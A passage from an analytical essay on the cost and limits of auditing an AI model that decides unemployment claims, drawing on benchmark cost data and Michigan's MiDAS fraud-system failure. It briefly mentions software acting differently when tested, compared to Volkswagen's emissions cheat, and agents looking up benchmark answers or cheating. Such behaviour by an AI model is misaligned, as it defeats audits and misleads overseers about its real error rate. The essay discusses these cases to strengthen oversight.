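Operators can often reduce this randomness, but the answer may still depend on wording. A claimant might write "I was let go" or "they ended my contract", and the agency might tell the model to "check" or to "scrutinise" the employer's account. Auditors who want to know whether names matter should therefore repeat the test with several versions of both the claim and the instructions. Five versions of each, with two names, make 50 combinations for every claim. Auditors can run all 50 through a model, but they could not realistically put them all to a human adjudicator. Even so, the results cover only the wordings tested.

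Free text also has no fixed list of attributes to change. If a formula uses 20 facts about a claimant, auditors can vary each one. A written statement contains many details that shouldn't affect the decision, and auditors have to guess which ones do. Narayanan describes a similar problem with Retorio, a tool that used AI to assess job applicants on video. When journalists thought to digitally add a bookshelf to the background, or glasses to the applicant's face, the same video received a much higher score.

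Software may also behave differently when it is being tested. A reader of O'Neil's post gave the example of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Auditors of a language model can reduce this risk by altering real claims rather than inventing them, and by sending the altered claims through the same system as all the others.

Unlike a formula, a language model can also explain its decisions in fluent prose, but the explanation is more generated text and may not describe what produced the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people, too, often construct their reasons afterwards. But auditors can test a model's explanation. If the explanation for a refusal is a missing payslip, they can add the payslip and run the claim again. If the model still refuses the claim, the missing payslip was not the whole reason.

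## How far does the cost of checking each decision fall?

Replacing 1,000 adjudicators with one model makes checking 1,000 times cheaper only in theory, because that figure comes from comparing a very rough audit of the model with a kind of supervision that hardly any agency pays for.

### The thousandfold saving

Suppose an agency has K adjudicators, reviews n decisions by each of them and pays c for each review. If one model takes over, the agency needs only n reviews in total, plus a fixed amount F to set up the audit:

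cost of supervising people = K × n × c

cost of auditing one model = F + n × c

The number of reviews depends on how precise the agency wants to be. Rearranging the margin-of-error formula gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the error rate and m is the margin. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of five percentage points either way, n is about 73. At an illustrative $50 a review, the invented agency would pay for 73,000 reviews, or $3.65 million, to measure every adjudicator this precisely. For the model it would pay for 73 reviews, or $3,650. Social Security's reviews of disability decisions cost roughly ten times as much each, but a higher price would raise both bills in proportion.

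The set-up cost reduces the saving. Before testing the model, the agency has to collect past claims, get experts to agree on the right answers and connect the tests to its system. If this work cost $200,000, to take an illustrative figure, the audit would come to about $204,000, and checking the staff would cost 18 times as much. An agency with fewer than about 56 adjudicators would then spend less by checking its staff.

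Seventy-three reviews also give only a rough estimate of the error rate. At a 5% error rate, reviewers would expect to find three or four mistakes. If they found four, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 13%. That may be precise enough to identify a very poor adjudicator, but for a model that decides a million claims a year, the range is about 15,000 to 130,000 wrong decisions.

The factor of 1,000 comes entirely from checking each person separately. If the agency only wants its overall error rate, 73 random decisions from the whole workforce are enough.

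An agency that checks its staff this way would not lower its measurement costs by switching to a model, but it would, for the first time, have a usable error rate for the decision-maker behind each claim.

### Many kinds of claim

A model's error rate may vary as much across kinds of claim as human error rates vary across adjudicators. If seasonal workers make up about 8% of claims, a model with an overall error rate of 5% could be wrong on 2% of ordinary layoff claims and 40% of seasonal workers' claims. The agency needs a separate sample of each kind of claim to detect this.

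With an illustrative 200 kinds of claim, the agency would need 14,600 reviews, which would cost $730,000. With 1,000 kinds, it would need 73,000 reviews, which would cost $3.65 million, the same as measuring every adjudicator.

Still, the agency can measure a model's performance on each kind of claim, although doing so is expensive. It couldn't do this for adjudicators on any budget. They also do better on some kinds of claim than on others, but measuring each person on each of 200 kinds would take 14.6 million reviews, and together they make only a million decisions a year.

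Reviewers also need a way to find the unusual claims. If one claim in 1,000 involves a strike, a random sample would need about 73,000 claims to include 73 strike claims. If the agency's records mark which claims involve strikes, reviewers can select those directly, but they can't do this for a kind of claim that nobody has thought to mark.

### Precision and rare faults

An error of five percentage points in an adjudicator's measured rate represents 50 claimants a year, and the same error for the model represents 50,000. The agency therefore has good reason to measure the model more precisely. The cost rises quickly as the margin narrows:

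| Margin either way | Reviews | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 73 | $3,650 |
| 1 point | about 1,825 | $91,000 |
| 0.5 points | about 7,300 | $365,000 |
| 0.1 points | about 182,500 | $9.1 million |

Estimating the error rate with a margin of error of a tenth of a percentage point costs more than twice as much as roughly measuring all 1,000 adjudicators. If the agency only wanted the error rate for last year's million claims, it could check fewer of them, because the sample would be a large share of the total. But it would still need to check about 154,000 claims, at a cost of $7.7 million.

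Auditors hope to find no failures of some kinds, such as refusing a claim because of the claimant's nationality, but a clean test doesn't show that the model never fails this way. If it does so at rate p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n clean tests, auditors can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

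After 73 clean tests, the model could still be failing on up to about 4% of claims, or 40,000 a year. Lowering that bound to 1,000 claims a year takes 3,000 clean tests, and lowering it to 100 takes 30,000, which cost $1.5 million at $50 each. To show that the model fails less than once in a million claims, auditors would need three million clean tests, three times the number of claims the agency decides in a year. A single failure among n tests raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

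The bound also depends on the test cases resembling real claims and on reviewers recognising failures. Auditors who suspect a particular weakness can often find it with far fewer tests designed to expose it, such as the paired claims that differ only in the claimant's name.

### How big should the audit be?

People who expect the cost per decision to fall sharply usually assume an audit of fixed size. If the agency spends n × c on testing and the model makes N decisions, the audit costs n × c / N per decision. Doubling N halves that cost.

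But a fault that slips through also does more damage when the model makes more decisions, so the agency should test more as it grows. Suppose that after n tests, the expected loss from undetected faults is a/n dollars per decision. This is a simplification, but it fits the 3/n bound, since twice as many clean tests rule out failure rates down to half the previous level. The total cost is then

F + c × n + a × N / n

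Each extra test adds to the middle term and reduces the last one. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

n = √(a × N / c)

The best number of tests therefore grows with the square root of the number of decisions. The audit and the losses it fails to prevent together come to 2√(a × c / N) per decision, excluding the set-up cost.

To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that a wrong decision does $500 of harm, that the expected rate of undetected faults after n tests is 1/n, and that each test costs $50:

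| Decisions a year | Best number of tests | Cost of tests | Tests plus expected losses, per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 316 | $16,000 | $3.16 |
| 1 million | 3,162 | $158,000 | $0.32 |
| 100 million | 31,623 | $1.6 million | $0.03 |

Every hundredfold increase in decisions cuts the cost of checking each one by a factor of ten. If the agency kept to 3,162 tests while its model went from a million decisions to 100 million, testing would cost less than a fifth of a cent per decision, but the expected losses would be $15.8 million, compared with $1.6 million under the larger audit.

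The square root depends on losses falling in proportion to 1/n. If the remaining faults get harder to find, so that losses fall only as 1/√n, the cost per decision falls as 1/∛N. A hundredfold increase in decisions would then cut that cost by a factor of less than five.

### What AI evaluations cost in practice

The $50 so far covers only having a person review a decision. Running the model on test cases also costs money, particularly if the model is an agent, which takes many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a database. The software that lets it do this is called a scaffold.

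The best public accounts of these costs come from tests on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Their 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at a task, cost about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. The average cost of an evaluation ranged from $13 to over $450, depending on the benchmark. They did not run one expensive model on a web-navigation benchmark because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.

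Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, breaks down the costs from the same leaderboard:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Median cost of one evaluation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Helps airline customers, using a database | $22 | $0.01 to $3.61 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the results of research papers | $66 | $0.05 to $11.33 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web searches | $140 | $0.05 to $17.14 |
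| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes faults in software | $163 | $0.08 to $32.00 |
| Online Mind2Web | Finds its way around websites | $276 | $0.02 to $5.37 |

Airline customer service is the closest of these to benefits work, and its median cost is 44 cents a task. At that price, the invented agency would spend $32 to run the model on 73 test claims and $3,650 to have people review the results, so human judgment accounts for almost all of the cost of an audit like this.

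The scaffold can affect the cost as much as the model does. On the web-navigation benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 for one combination of model and scaffold and $1,577 for another, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Hugging Face's post *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a $22,000 experiment by Exgentic that found a 33-fold spread in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks. An agency can't save money by auditing its model in a cheaper scaffold than the one it uses, because the scaffold also affects accuracy.

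The computing bill also leaves out a lot of labour. According to Kapoor and colleagues, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week before they built shared software for the task. They also had to throw away a full set of test results they had paid for, after discovering that the customer-service scaffold they used contained examples from the test itself.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has similar trouble when it measures the length of task that a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff launch six runs on each task, about 1,000 in all, which should take about a day. In practice the process takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people check any run in which the model may have cheated.

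### Paying for reliability

Most of the leaderboard's figures come from one attempt at each task, but an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance dropped from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs.

If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, the agent would succeed eight times in a row less than 2% of the time. The much higher figure of 25% means the agent handles some tasks dependably and is erratic on others. METR found a similar pattern with GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Newer models can do more, but you still can't tell from an average success rate which cases they handle erratically.

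Hugging Face calculates that repeating every run eight times would raise the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. The invented agency could check its model's consistency for much less. Testing eight different claims gives a better estimate of the overall error rate than testing one claim eight times, so the agency needs repeats only to measure noise. It could run 500 claims eight times each for about $1,760, at 44 cents a run. As in a noise audit of people, nobody would need to know the right answers. Reviewers could then concentrate on the claims where the model gave conflicting answers.

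This is one area where the saving over human supervision is very large. The same 4,000 decisions would take one adjudicator four years.

### Can auditors use shorter tests?

Researchers can greatly shorten benchmarks made up of fixed questions with short answers. Hugging Face describes an analysis of HELM, a broad set of language-model tests from Stanford, in which researchers cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another team cut 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated scores to within about 2%.

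Agent benchmarks can be shortened much less. They contain only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each task is long. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because a task that all agents pass or all fail doesn't help separate good agents from bad ones. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, which Hugging Face describes as a 2 to 3.5-fold reduction.

These shorter tests preserved rankings well. Even in the hardest comparison, where the agents' scaffolds were new to the method, the best way of choosing tasks put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. But the tests were much worse at predicting an agent's actual score. R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, fell from 0.90 in the easiest comparison to 0.65 with new scaffolds.

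An agency could therefore use a short test to choose between two suppliers, but not to find out whether its error rate is below 5%. Dropping the easy tasks would make the problem worse, because most benefit claims are fairly routine and the agency particularly needs to know how often the model gets those wrong.

*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares 14 ways of choosing tasks in advance, on ten agent benchmarks, both to estimate actual success rates and to find failures. Running a fifth of the tasks cut the cost of one coding evaluation from $225 to $47 and of another from $114 to $20. Methods borrowed from ordinary software testing gave better estimates of the success rate, but asking a language model to pick difficult tasks exposed more failures early. An agency that wants both an error rate and a list of faults may need a different sample for each.

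These methods mainly save on computing, which is a small part of the agency's bill. People still need to review enough claims.

### Measuring capability and deciding on deployment

Nearly all of these published costs are for measuring what an AI system can do. But an agency deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know how often the system gets the agency's own cases wrong and how much harm those mistakes do.

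A benchmark score can be a poor guide to how an agent behaves. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same score, zero, to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. They used a language model to search the records of agents' runs and found that some agents had booked flights with the wrong card and some had looked up the answers online instead of doing the task. Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks under an airline benchmark's original scoring.

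A benefits system also needs to be more reliable than the thresholds METR reports, which are the task lengths at which it expects a model to succeed 50% or 80% of the time. Those thresholds are useful for tracking progress, but a system that was right 80% of the time would misjudge 200,000 of the invented agency's claimants a year. METR explains that measuring a 99% success rate would take many more tasks, and that the results would be more sensitive to broken tasks. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 1% at a given task length takes about 300 tests of that length without a failure, but METR's tasks vary widely in length.

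Models can also perform much worse in real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates of the length of task models can handle are 33 times the length they handle inside OpenAI and 41 times the length they handle inside Google. The two kinds of task differ in many ways, so the exact ratios may not mean much. But an agency would be unwise to treat a supplier's benchmark results as evidence of how well a model will handle the agency's own claims.

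Capability itself is becoming harder to measure. By May, METR was warning that its results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks, as well as open-ended ones that software can't mark automatically.

Long tasks are expensive mainly because people have to do them too. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks to learn how hard each one is. An earlier METR benchmark, RE-Bench, used 71 expert attempts at research problems, with each attempt limited to eight hours. At an illustrative $100 an hour, up to 570 hours of expert work would cost up to about $57,000. Hugging Face puts the computing cost of one pass through the benchmark at $140 to $840.

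The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in these times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the measured task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10%.

Unemployment claims don't get longer as models improve, so the agency avoids much of this difficulty as long as the model only decides claims. If the agency later lets the model interview employers and gather evidence, each review will take longer and cost more.

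The cost of hiring outsiders to do all this depends heavily on scope. Cottier (2025) suggests in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely evaluation of new AI capabilities could cost millions of dollars a year. The invented agency's question is much narrower. Using the illustrative figures above, it would pay $200,000 to set up the audit, $158,000 for 3,162 human reviews and about $1,400 to run the model on those claims. The total is roughly $360,000, or 36 cents per decision.

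The first audit of the model would cost about a tenth of the $3.65 million needed to measure every adjudicator. But if the agency had been reviewing only 3,600 decisions a year, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals does, it would have been spending $180,000 a year at $50 per review, about half the cost of that audit.

### Are human reviewers becoming the scarce resource?

Some economists expect checking to become the main limit on the use of AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing improves, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which don't improve nearly as fast. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

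They argue that this explains why AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where people could check the output in seconds. As agents take on longer work, firms that skip checking gain an advantage over those that don't, and hidden mistakes build up.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. People become experts by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs removes the training that produces senior reviewers. Meanwhile, existing experts turn what they know into data that helps replace them. The invented agency could easily have this problem. Its best reviewers would be former adjudicators, and ten years after it stops hiring adjudicators, it may struggle to find anyone who has decided a difficult claim.

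The agency's spending fits part of this argument, since people account for about 99% of its testing costs once the audit is set up. But it needs few reviewers. An adjudicator decides 1,000 claims a year, so 3,162 reviews would take three or four people a year, or perhaps ten people if a careful review takes three times as long as a decision. At 100 million decisions, the best audit would need only ten times as many reviews. For large numbers of similar decisions, a shortage of reviewers' hours therefore seems unlikely to limit measurement, although skilled and independent reviewers could still be hard to find.

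If a fixed share of claimants dispute their results and a person must look at each dispute, the work of correcting individual decisions grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and the square-root relationship does not reduce it.

Cheaper AI could take over some of the checking. Cottier reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also find a rapid fall, which they attribute to competition, better hardware and more efficient algorithms.

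The newest models are not necessarily cheaper to test, because they often do more work on each question. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, which covers models from 2024 and early 2025, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 running OpenAI's o1 through seven benchmarks and $109 on the older GPT-4o. The newer model produced about eight times as much text and cost more per word. But an agency that only needs its model to decide unemployment claims can wait for models capable of that to get cheaper.

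AI can also do the grading. On PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to replicate 20 research papers, a small model grades the attempts against thousands of criteria for $66 a paper, according to Hugging Face. A larger model would cost about $830 a paper. Grading a benefits decision should be far simpler. At an illustrative five cents each, AI could grade all one million of the agency's decisions for $50,000.

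Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. Current models also struggle with some of the judgment that checking requires. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models improved at designing evaluations within a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for the newest ones.

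An agency can allow for an imperfect grader by having people check its work. Suppose the AI grader marks 60,000 of the million decisions as suspect and passes the other 940,000. Reviewers then take 500 decisions from each group. They find that 70% of the suspect decisions are wrong and so are 1% of those the grader passed, which implies about 51,400 wrong decisions, or 5.1%. The margin of error is about 0.85 percentage points. Without the grader, the agency would need about 2,600 human reviews for the same precision, so the grader saves it about 60% of the human work on measurement. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

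The grader helps more with finding the claimants who got the wrong answer. If 5% of decisions are wrong and reviewers search at random, they read an average of 20 files to find each mistake, which costs $1,000. If they read only the 60,000 suspect decisions, they find 42,000 mistakes at about $71 each. The grader passed the other 9,400 mistakes, which would include any it missed because it shares a weakness with the model. Finding these by searching the passed decisions at random would cost $5,000 each.

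## What changes when one fault can reach every decision?

An agency that replaces many decision-makers with one model can keep the same average number of mistakes and still make a very bad year much more likely. When 1,000 adjudicators work separately, one person's bad habits harm only that person's claimants, and over a million decisions the differences between careless and careful adjudicators largely average out. If one model makes all the decisions, its faults can affect every claimant, and there are no other decision-makers to offset them.

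### The same average, a wider range

At a 5% error rate, the invented agency should expect 50,000 errors a year whether or not those errors are related. The number it actually gets will vary around 50,000, and how widely depends on the correlation. Statisticians measure this spread by the variance, which for the number of errors is

variance = N × p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

N is the number of decisions, p is the chance that any one of them is wrong, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors in any two decisions. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two decisions are always right or wrong together. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is roughly how far the actual number of errors typically is from the expected number.

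Each decision adds p(1 − p) to the variance, and each pair of decisions, counted once in each direction, adds ρ × p(1 − p). A million decisions make about a trillion such pairs, so even a very weak correlation can add more to the variance than all the individual decisions combined.

A correlation of 0.01 is weak. At an error rate of 5%, it means that finding one wrong decision raises the chance that another is wrong from 5% to 5.95%. But its effect depends on which decisions it links:

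| How the errors are related | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50,000 | about 218 |
| ρ = 0.01 within each adjudicator's cases only | 50,000 | about 720 |
| ρ = 0.01 across all cases | 50,000 | about 21,800 |

The middle row comes from applying the formula to each adjudicator's 1,000 cases and adding up the 1,000 variances. Here a correlation of 0.01 just means that some adjudicators are better than others, and error rates of 3% and 7% are both fairly ordinary. Those differences mostly average out over the workforce.

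A hidden fault could produce the last row. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the model has such a fault. With the fault it gets 93,600 claims wrong, and without it 39,100. The expected number of errors is still 50,000, but the actual number in any year will be close to either 39,100 or 93,600. Deciding more claims wouldn't bring the error rate closer to the expected rate, because the same model would decide them too.

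This spread reflects the agency's uncertainty before it checks the model. A model in use either has the fault or doesn't, and reviewers could easily distinguish an error rate of 9.4% from one of 3.9% by checking a random sample of 1,000 files. An audit can therefore remove most of the extra risk, as long as the reviewers recognise the errors.

### When the spread matters

If every wrong decision does the same harm, expected harm depends only on the expected number of errors. At an illustrative $500 per error, 50,000 expected errors do $25 million of expected harm in all three rows of the table. On that basis, the agency should prefer a model that is wrong 4% of the time to staff who are wrong 5% of the time, however correlated the model's errors are.

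The spread matters when the agency can correct only a limited number of mistakes a year. Suppose the limit is 60,000 claims. That is plenty if errors are independent. But if the model has the hidden fault, 33,600 people have to wait until the following year, even though the average number of errors is well within the agency's capacity. Michigan had this problem with its fraud system. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

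Waiting can also make harm irreversible. An agency can refund a penalty, but it can't easily give back a house that the claimant lost while waiting. A backlog causes more of these losses, but one family's loss doesn't make another's worse, so the total harm is still the sum of the individual harms.

Some damage happens only when there are many mistakes. In Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015), the lawyer David Blanchard says he tells people not to apply for unemployment benefits in Michigan unless their case is a slam dunk. A few scattered errors would hardly have led him to give that advice.

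### How MiDAS inferred fraud

Michigan's system, MiDAS, went live in October 2013. The December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, explains how it worked.

MiDAS compared claimants' records with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. The state asked employers to break the wages down by week. If an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a woman collected benefits in January, started a job in mid-February and earned $6,500 by the end of March. MiDAS would treat her as having earned $500 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks when she had no job.

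The system then sent her a questionnaire about whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits, with a list of possible answers. She had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If she missed the deadline, the system's "logic trees" (chains of if-then rules) produced a finding of intentional fraud. They did the same if she chose "I needed the money" as her reason, even if she had denied giving false information.

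Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched up to six years back, so it accused people who had long since stopped collecting benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. The emails telling them to log in did not mention fraud. When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, the system kept sending letters to the same addresses.

Michigan law counts a false statement as fraud only if it is intentional, but MiDAS had no way to determine a claimant's intent. When it found fraud, it billed the claimant for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty, which was four times the overpayment if the overpayment was $500 or more. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, the state could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

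The state stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases automatically in August 2015, after 22 months. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the cases from this period involved 49,910 people. The agency reviewed 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed, and appeals had already settled another 4,955. These add up to 67,739 cases, so the court's figure of 67,740 "individuals" almost certainly counts cases rather than people.

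### What the published error rates measure

Accounts of MiDAS quote very different error rates, because they describe different sets of cases:

| Share of fraud findings reversed | Cases |
|---|---|
| 93% | The first 22,427 computer-decided cases the agency reviewed, in 2016 |
| 85% | All 40,195 computer-decided cases without an appeal |
| 44% | 22,589 cases that the computer started and then referred to an investigator |
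| 70% | The last two groups together, 62,784 cases |

The 93% figure, made famous by reports such as The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016), covers only the first batch. If that batch falls entirely within the 40,195 computer-decided cases, the agency must have reversed only about 74% of the rest of those cases. In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl applies the 93% rate to more than 60,000 findings, which would make at least 55,800 of them false. But the agency's full review reversed 43,928, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

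Judges were harsher, upholding only 8% of the fraud findings appealed to them, according to FOX 17. But people with good cases were probably more likely to appeal, and the other 92% included findings that judges modified or sent back as well as those they threw out.

Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the cases it reversed, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore often right about the overpayment but wrong about the fraud, the finding that led to the huge penalty.

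### People who follow the same rule

The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and theirs may have been stronger to begin with. The error rates of 85% for the computer and 44% for cases with an investigator therefore don't show that human involvement cut the error rate by half.

It isn't clear how many cases people decided. In its review, the agency counted 64% of the unappealed cases as decided by computer, but the court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of all the findings might have been "auto-adjudicated". People used that term inconsistently. For example, an employee might open a case and MiDAS might close it overnight.

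A 44% error rate is terrible, and many of the investigators' mistakes had a common cause. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the agency's review, covers 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them, and 72% of those reversals involved averaging wages over a quarter. That one practice, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed, had contributed to nearly 5,000 wrong findings in cases that people had handled.

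Michelle Davison's case shows how this could happen. Davison had probably moved before the questionnaire arrived, and she never answered it. A claims examiner swore that he had decided the case himself and that his manager had approved it. The system's log lists employees' names beside every step but one. But staff used the same logic trees as the computer, so they would both treat a missing answer as fraud. Davison won an appeal in 2017.

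A workforce with a common rulebook therefore has some correlation between errors across all its cases, which the middle row of the earlier table leaves out. If that correlation were just 0.001 at the invented agency, the standard deviation would rise from about 720 errors to about 6,900. Quotas could have a similar effect, because people who are short of time may all skip the same steps.

Still, people can resist a bad rule. The court quotes CSG, a contractor on the project, which recommended automation partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought the penalty was too harsh. That reluctance may well have varied between employees, and a noise audit would have counted the variation as a defect, but the reluctance also protected claimants. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that the number of people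 suspected of fraud rose fivefold soon after MiDAS replaced the old system.

### Finding and reversing a shared fault

A shared fault should be easier to find than scattered mistakes because it leaves a pattern. Since 85% of MiDAS's own unappealed findings were wrong, a random sample of ten would have had a 99% chance of including at least six wrong ones. At the $50 a review assumed for the invented agency, checking those ten would have cost $500.

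Once someone understands the fault, they can also search for everyone it affected, which they couldn't do for 50,000 unrelated mistakes. One claimant in the federal case, Khadija Cole, pointed to a notice that listed her earnings as exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. Few hourly workers have earnings that regular, so a search for 13 identical weekly wages would have produced a good list of suspect cases.

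The pattern in MiDAS's mistakes was visible to people outside the agency. At a hearing in June 2015, Blanchard showed a judge a spreadsheet of one client's wages. She had started work on Valentine's Day, but the state had spread her pay back to the beginning of January and wanted more than $11,000 from her. The judge promptly dismissed the fraud claim. Lawyers elsewhere had noticed a spike in appeals, according to Charette, and the agency had received internal warnings. It still took years to put things right:

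| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | MiDAS goes live |
| April 2015 | Claimants sue state officials in federal court |
| August 2015 | The agency stops automatic fraud decisions |
| November 2015 | The US Department of Labor reports that the agency's practices broke federal law |
| December 2016 | The first review finds that 93% of the cases it covered were wrong |
| August 2017 | The agency finishes reviewing the unappealed cases |
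| January 2024 | A state court approves $20 million in damages |

During the 22 months that MiDAS decided cases, the state made an average of about 2,000 fraud findings a month that it later reversed.

Ordinary quality review might not have found the fault any sooner. Averaging wages and treating silence as guilt were the agency's own rules, so a reviewer who applied those rules would have marked the findings correct. Many of the accused didn't know they had anything to appeal. The agency also had reasons not to examine the findings closely. It presented the extra fraud findings as a success, and The Guardian reports that the fund holding the penalties grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016.

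The delay after August 2015 had little to do with detection. In WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*, a spokesman for the agency said there was "nothing wrong with the system" and blamed inaccurate information from employers. He also said state law barred the agency from reopening cases more than a year old. Federal officials disagreed with that reading of the law, and Michigan risked losing $100 million in federal funding if it did not re-examine the cases.

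Reversing the findings in bulk worked for some of the faults. According to the court, examiners overturned every fraud finding that relied on a claimant's failure to respond. They also reversed findings that relied on averaged wages, unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. But this took separate work for each fault. The court refused to let the claimants sue as one large group, partly because different flaws had harmed different people. It thought only one group might suit a collective case, the people whom the agency had found guilty solely because they hadn't returned the questionnaire. (The legal dispute was about whether claimants had received fair notice, which is a different question from whether the findings were correct.)

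Refunds depended on finding people, too. By February 2019 the state had returned more than $20.8 million, but about 500 people had still not claimed their refunds, and the state asked the public to help find them (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). Some may have moved, which may also be why they never saw the accusation.

People lost more than the refunds covered. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* reports that the state had also brought criminal charges against 186 people, which it dropped in 2017. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes foreclosures, bankruptcies and credit checks that people were still failing years later. The $20 million in damages went to about 3,000 people. Michigan Public's *State says it will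 pay $20 million to people wrongly accused* reports that the settlement excluded anyone whose money the state first took before March 9, 2015, so many of those accused earliest got nothing.

Other shared faults, such as the coding error that produced wrong credit scores at the credit bureau Equifax, may be simpler to fix than this one. But any shared fault does more harm the longer it goes uncorrected. The invented agency's hidden fault adds 54,500 wrong decisions a year. If the agency corrects it within a month, it will have about 4,500 extra claims to put right, but if it takes 22 months, as Michigan did, it will have about 100,000.

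## Does it matter if many institutions rely on the same model?

If 20 states bought the same model to decide unemployment claims, they could share the cost of auditing it, but a fault the auditors missed could affect claimants in all 20. Reliance by many institutions on the same model, or on very similar ones, is called a monoculture. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field grows the same crop.

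Monoculture is already common in hiring, so most of the research is about employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used algorithms from one supplier, HireVue.

### How a better model can lead to worse hiring

A shared model can do harm even if it has no hidden fault. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms can make worse hires when they all use the same model than when each relies on its own recruiters, even if the model is more accurate than those recruiters.

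In their main example, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. The two recruiters are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

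Suppose there are three applicants and both firms want the best one, Maria. A recruiter ranks Maria first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60.2% of the time. (These figures are illustrative. They use one of the paper's models of error, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of applicants it puts in the wrong order.) Each firm's chance of hiring Maria is then:

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
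|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

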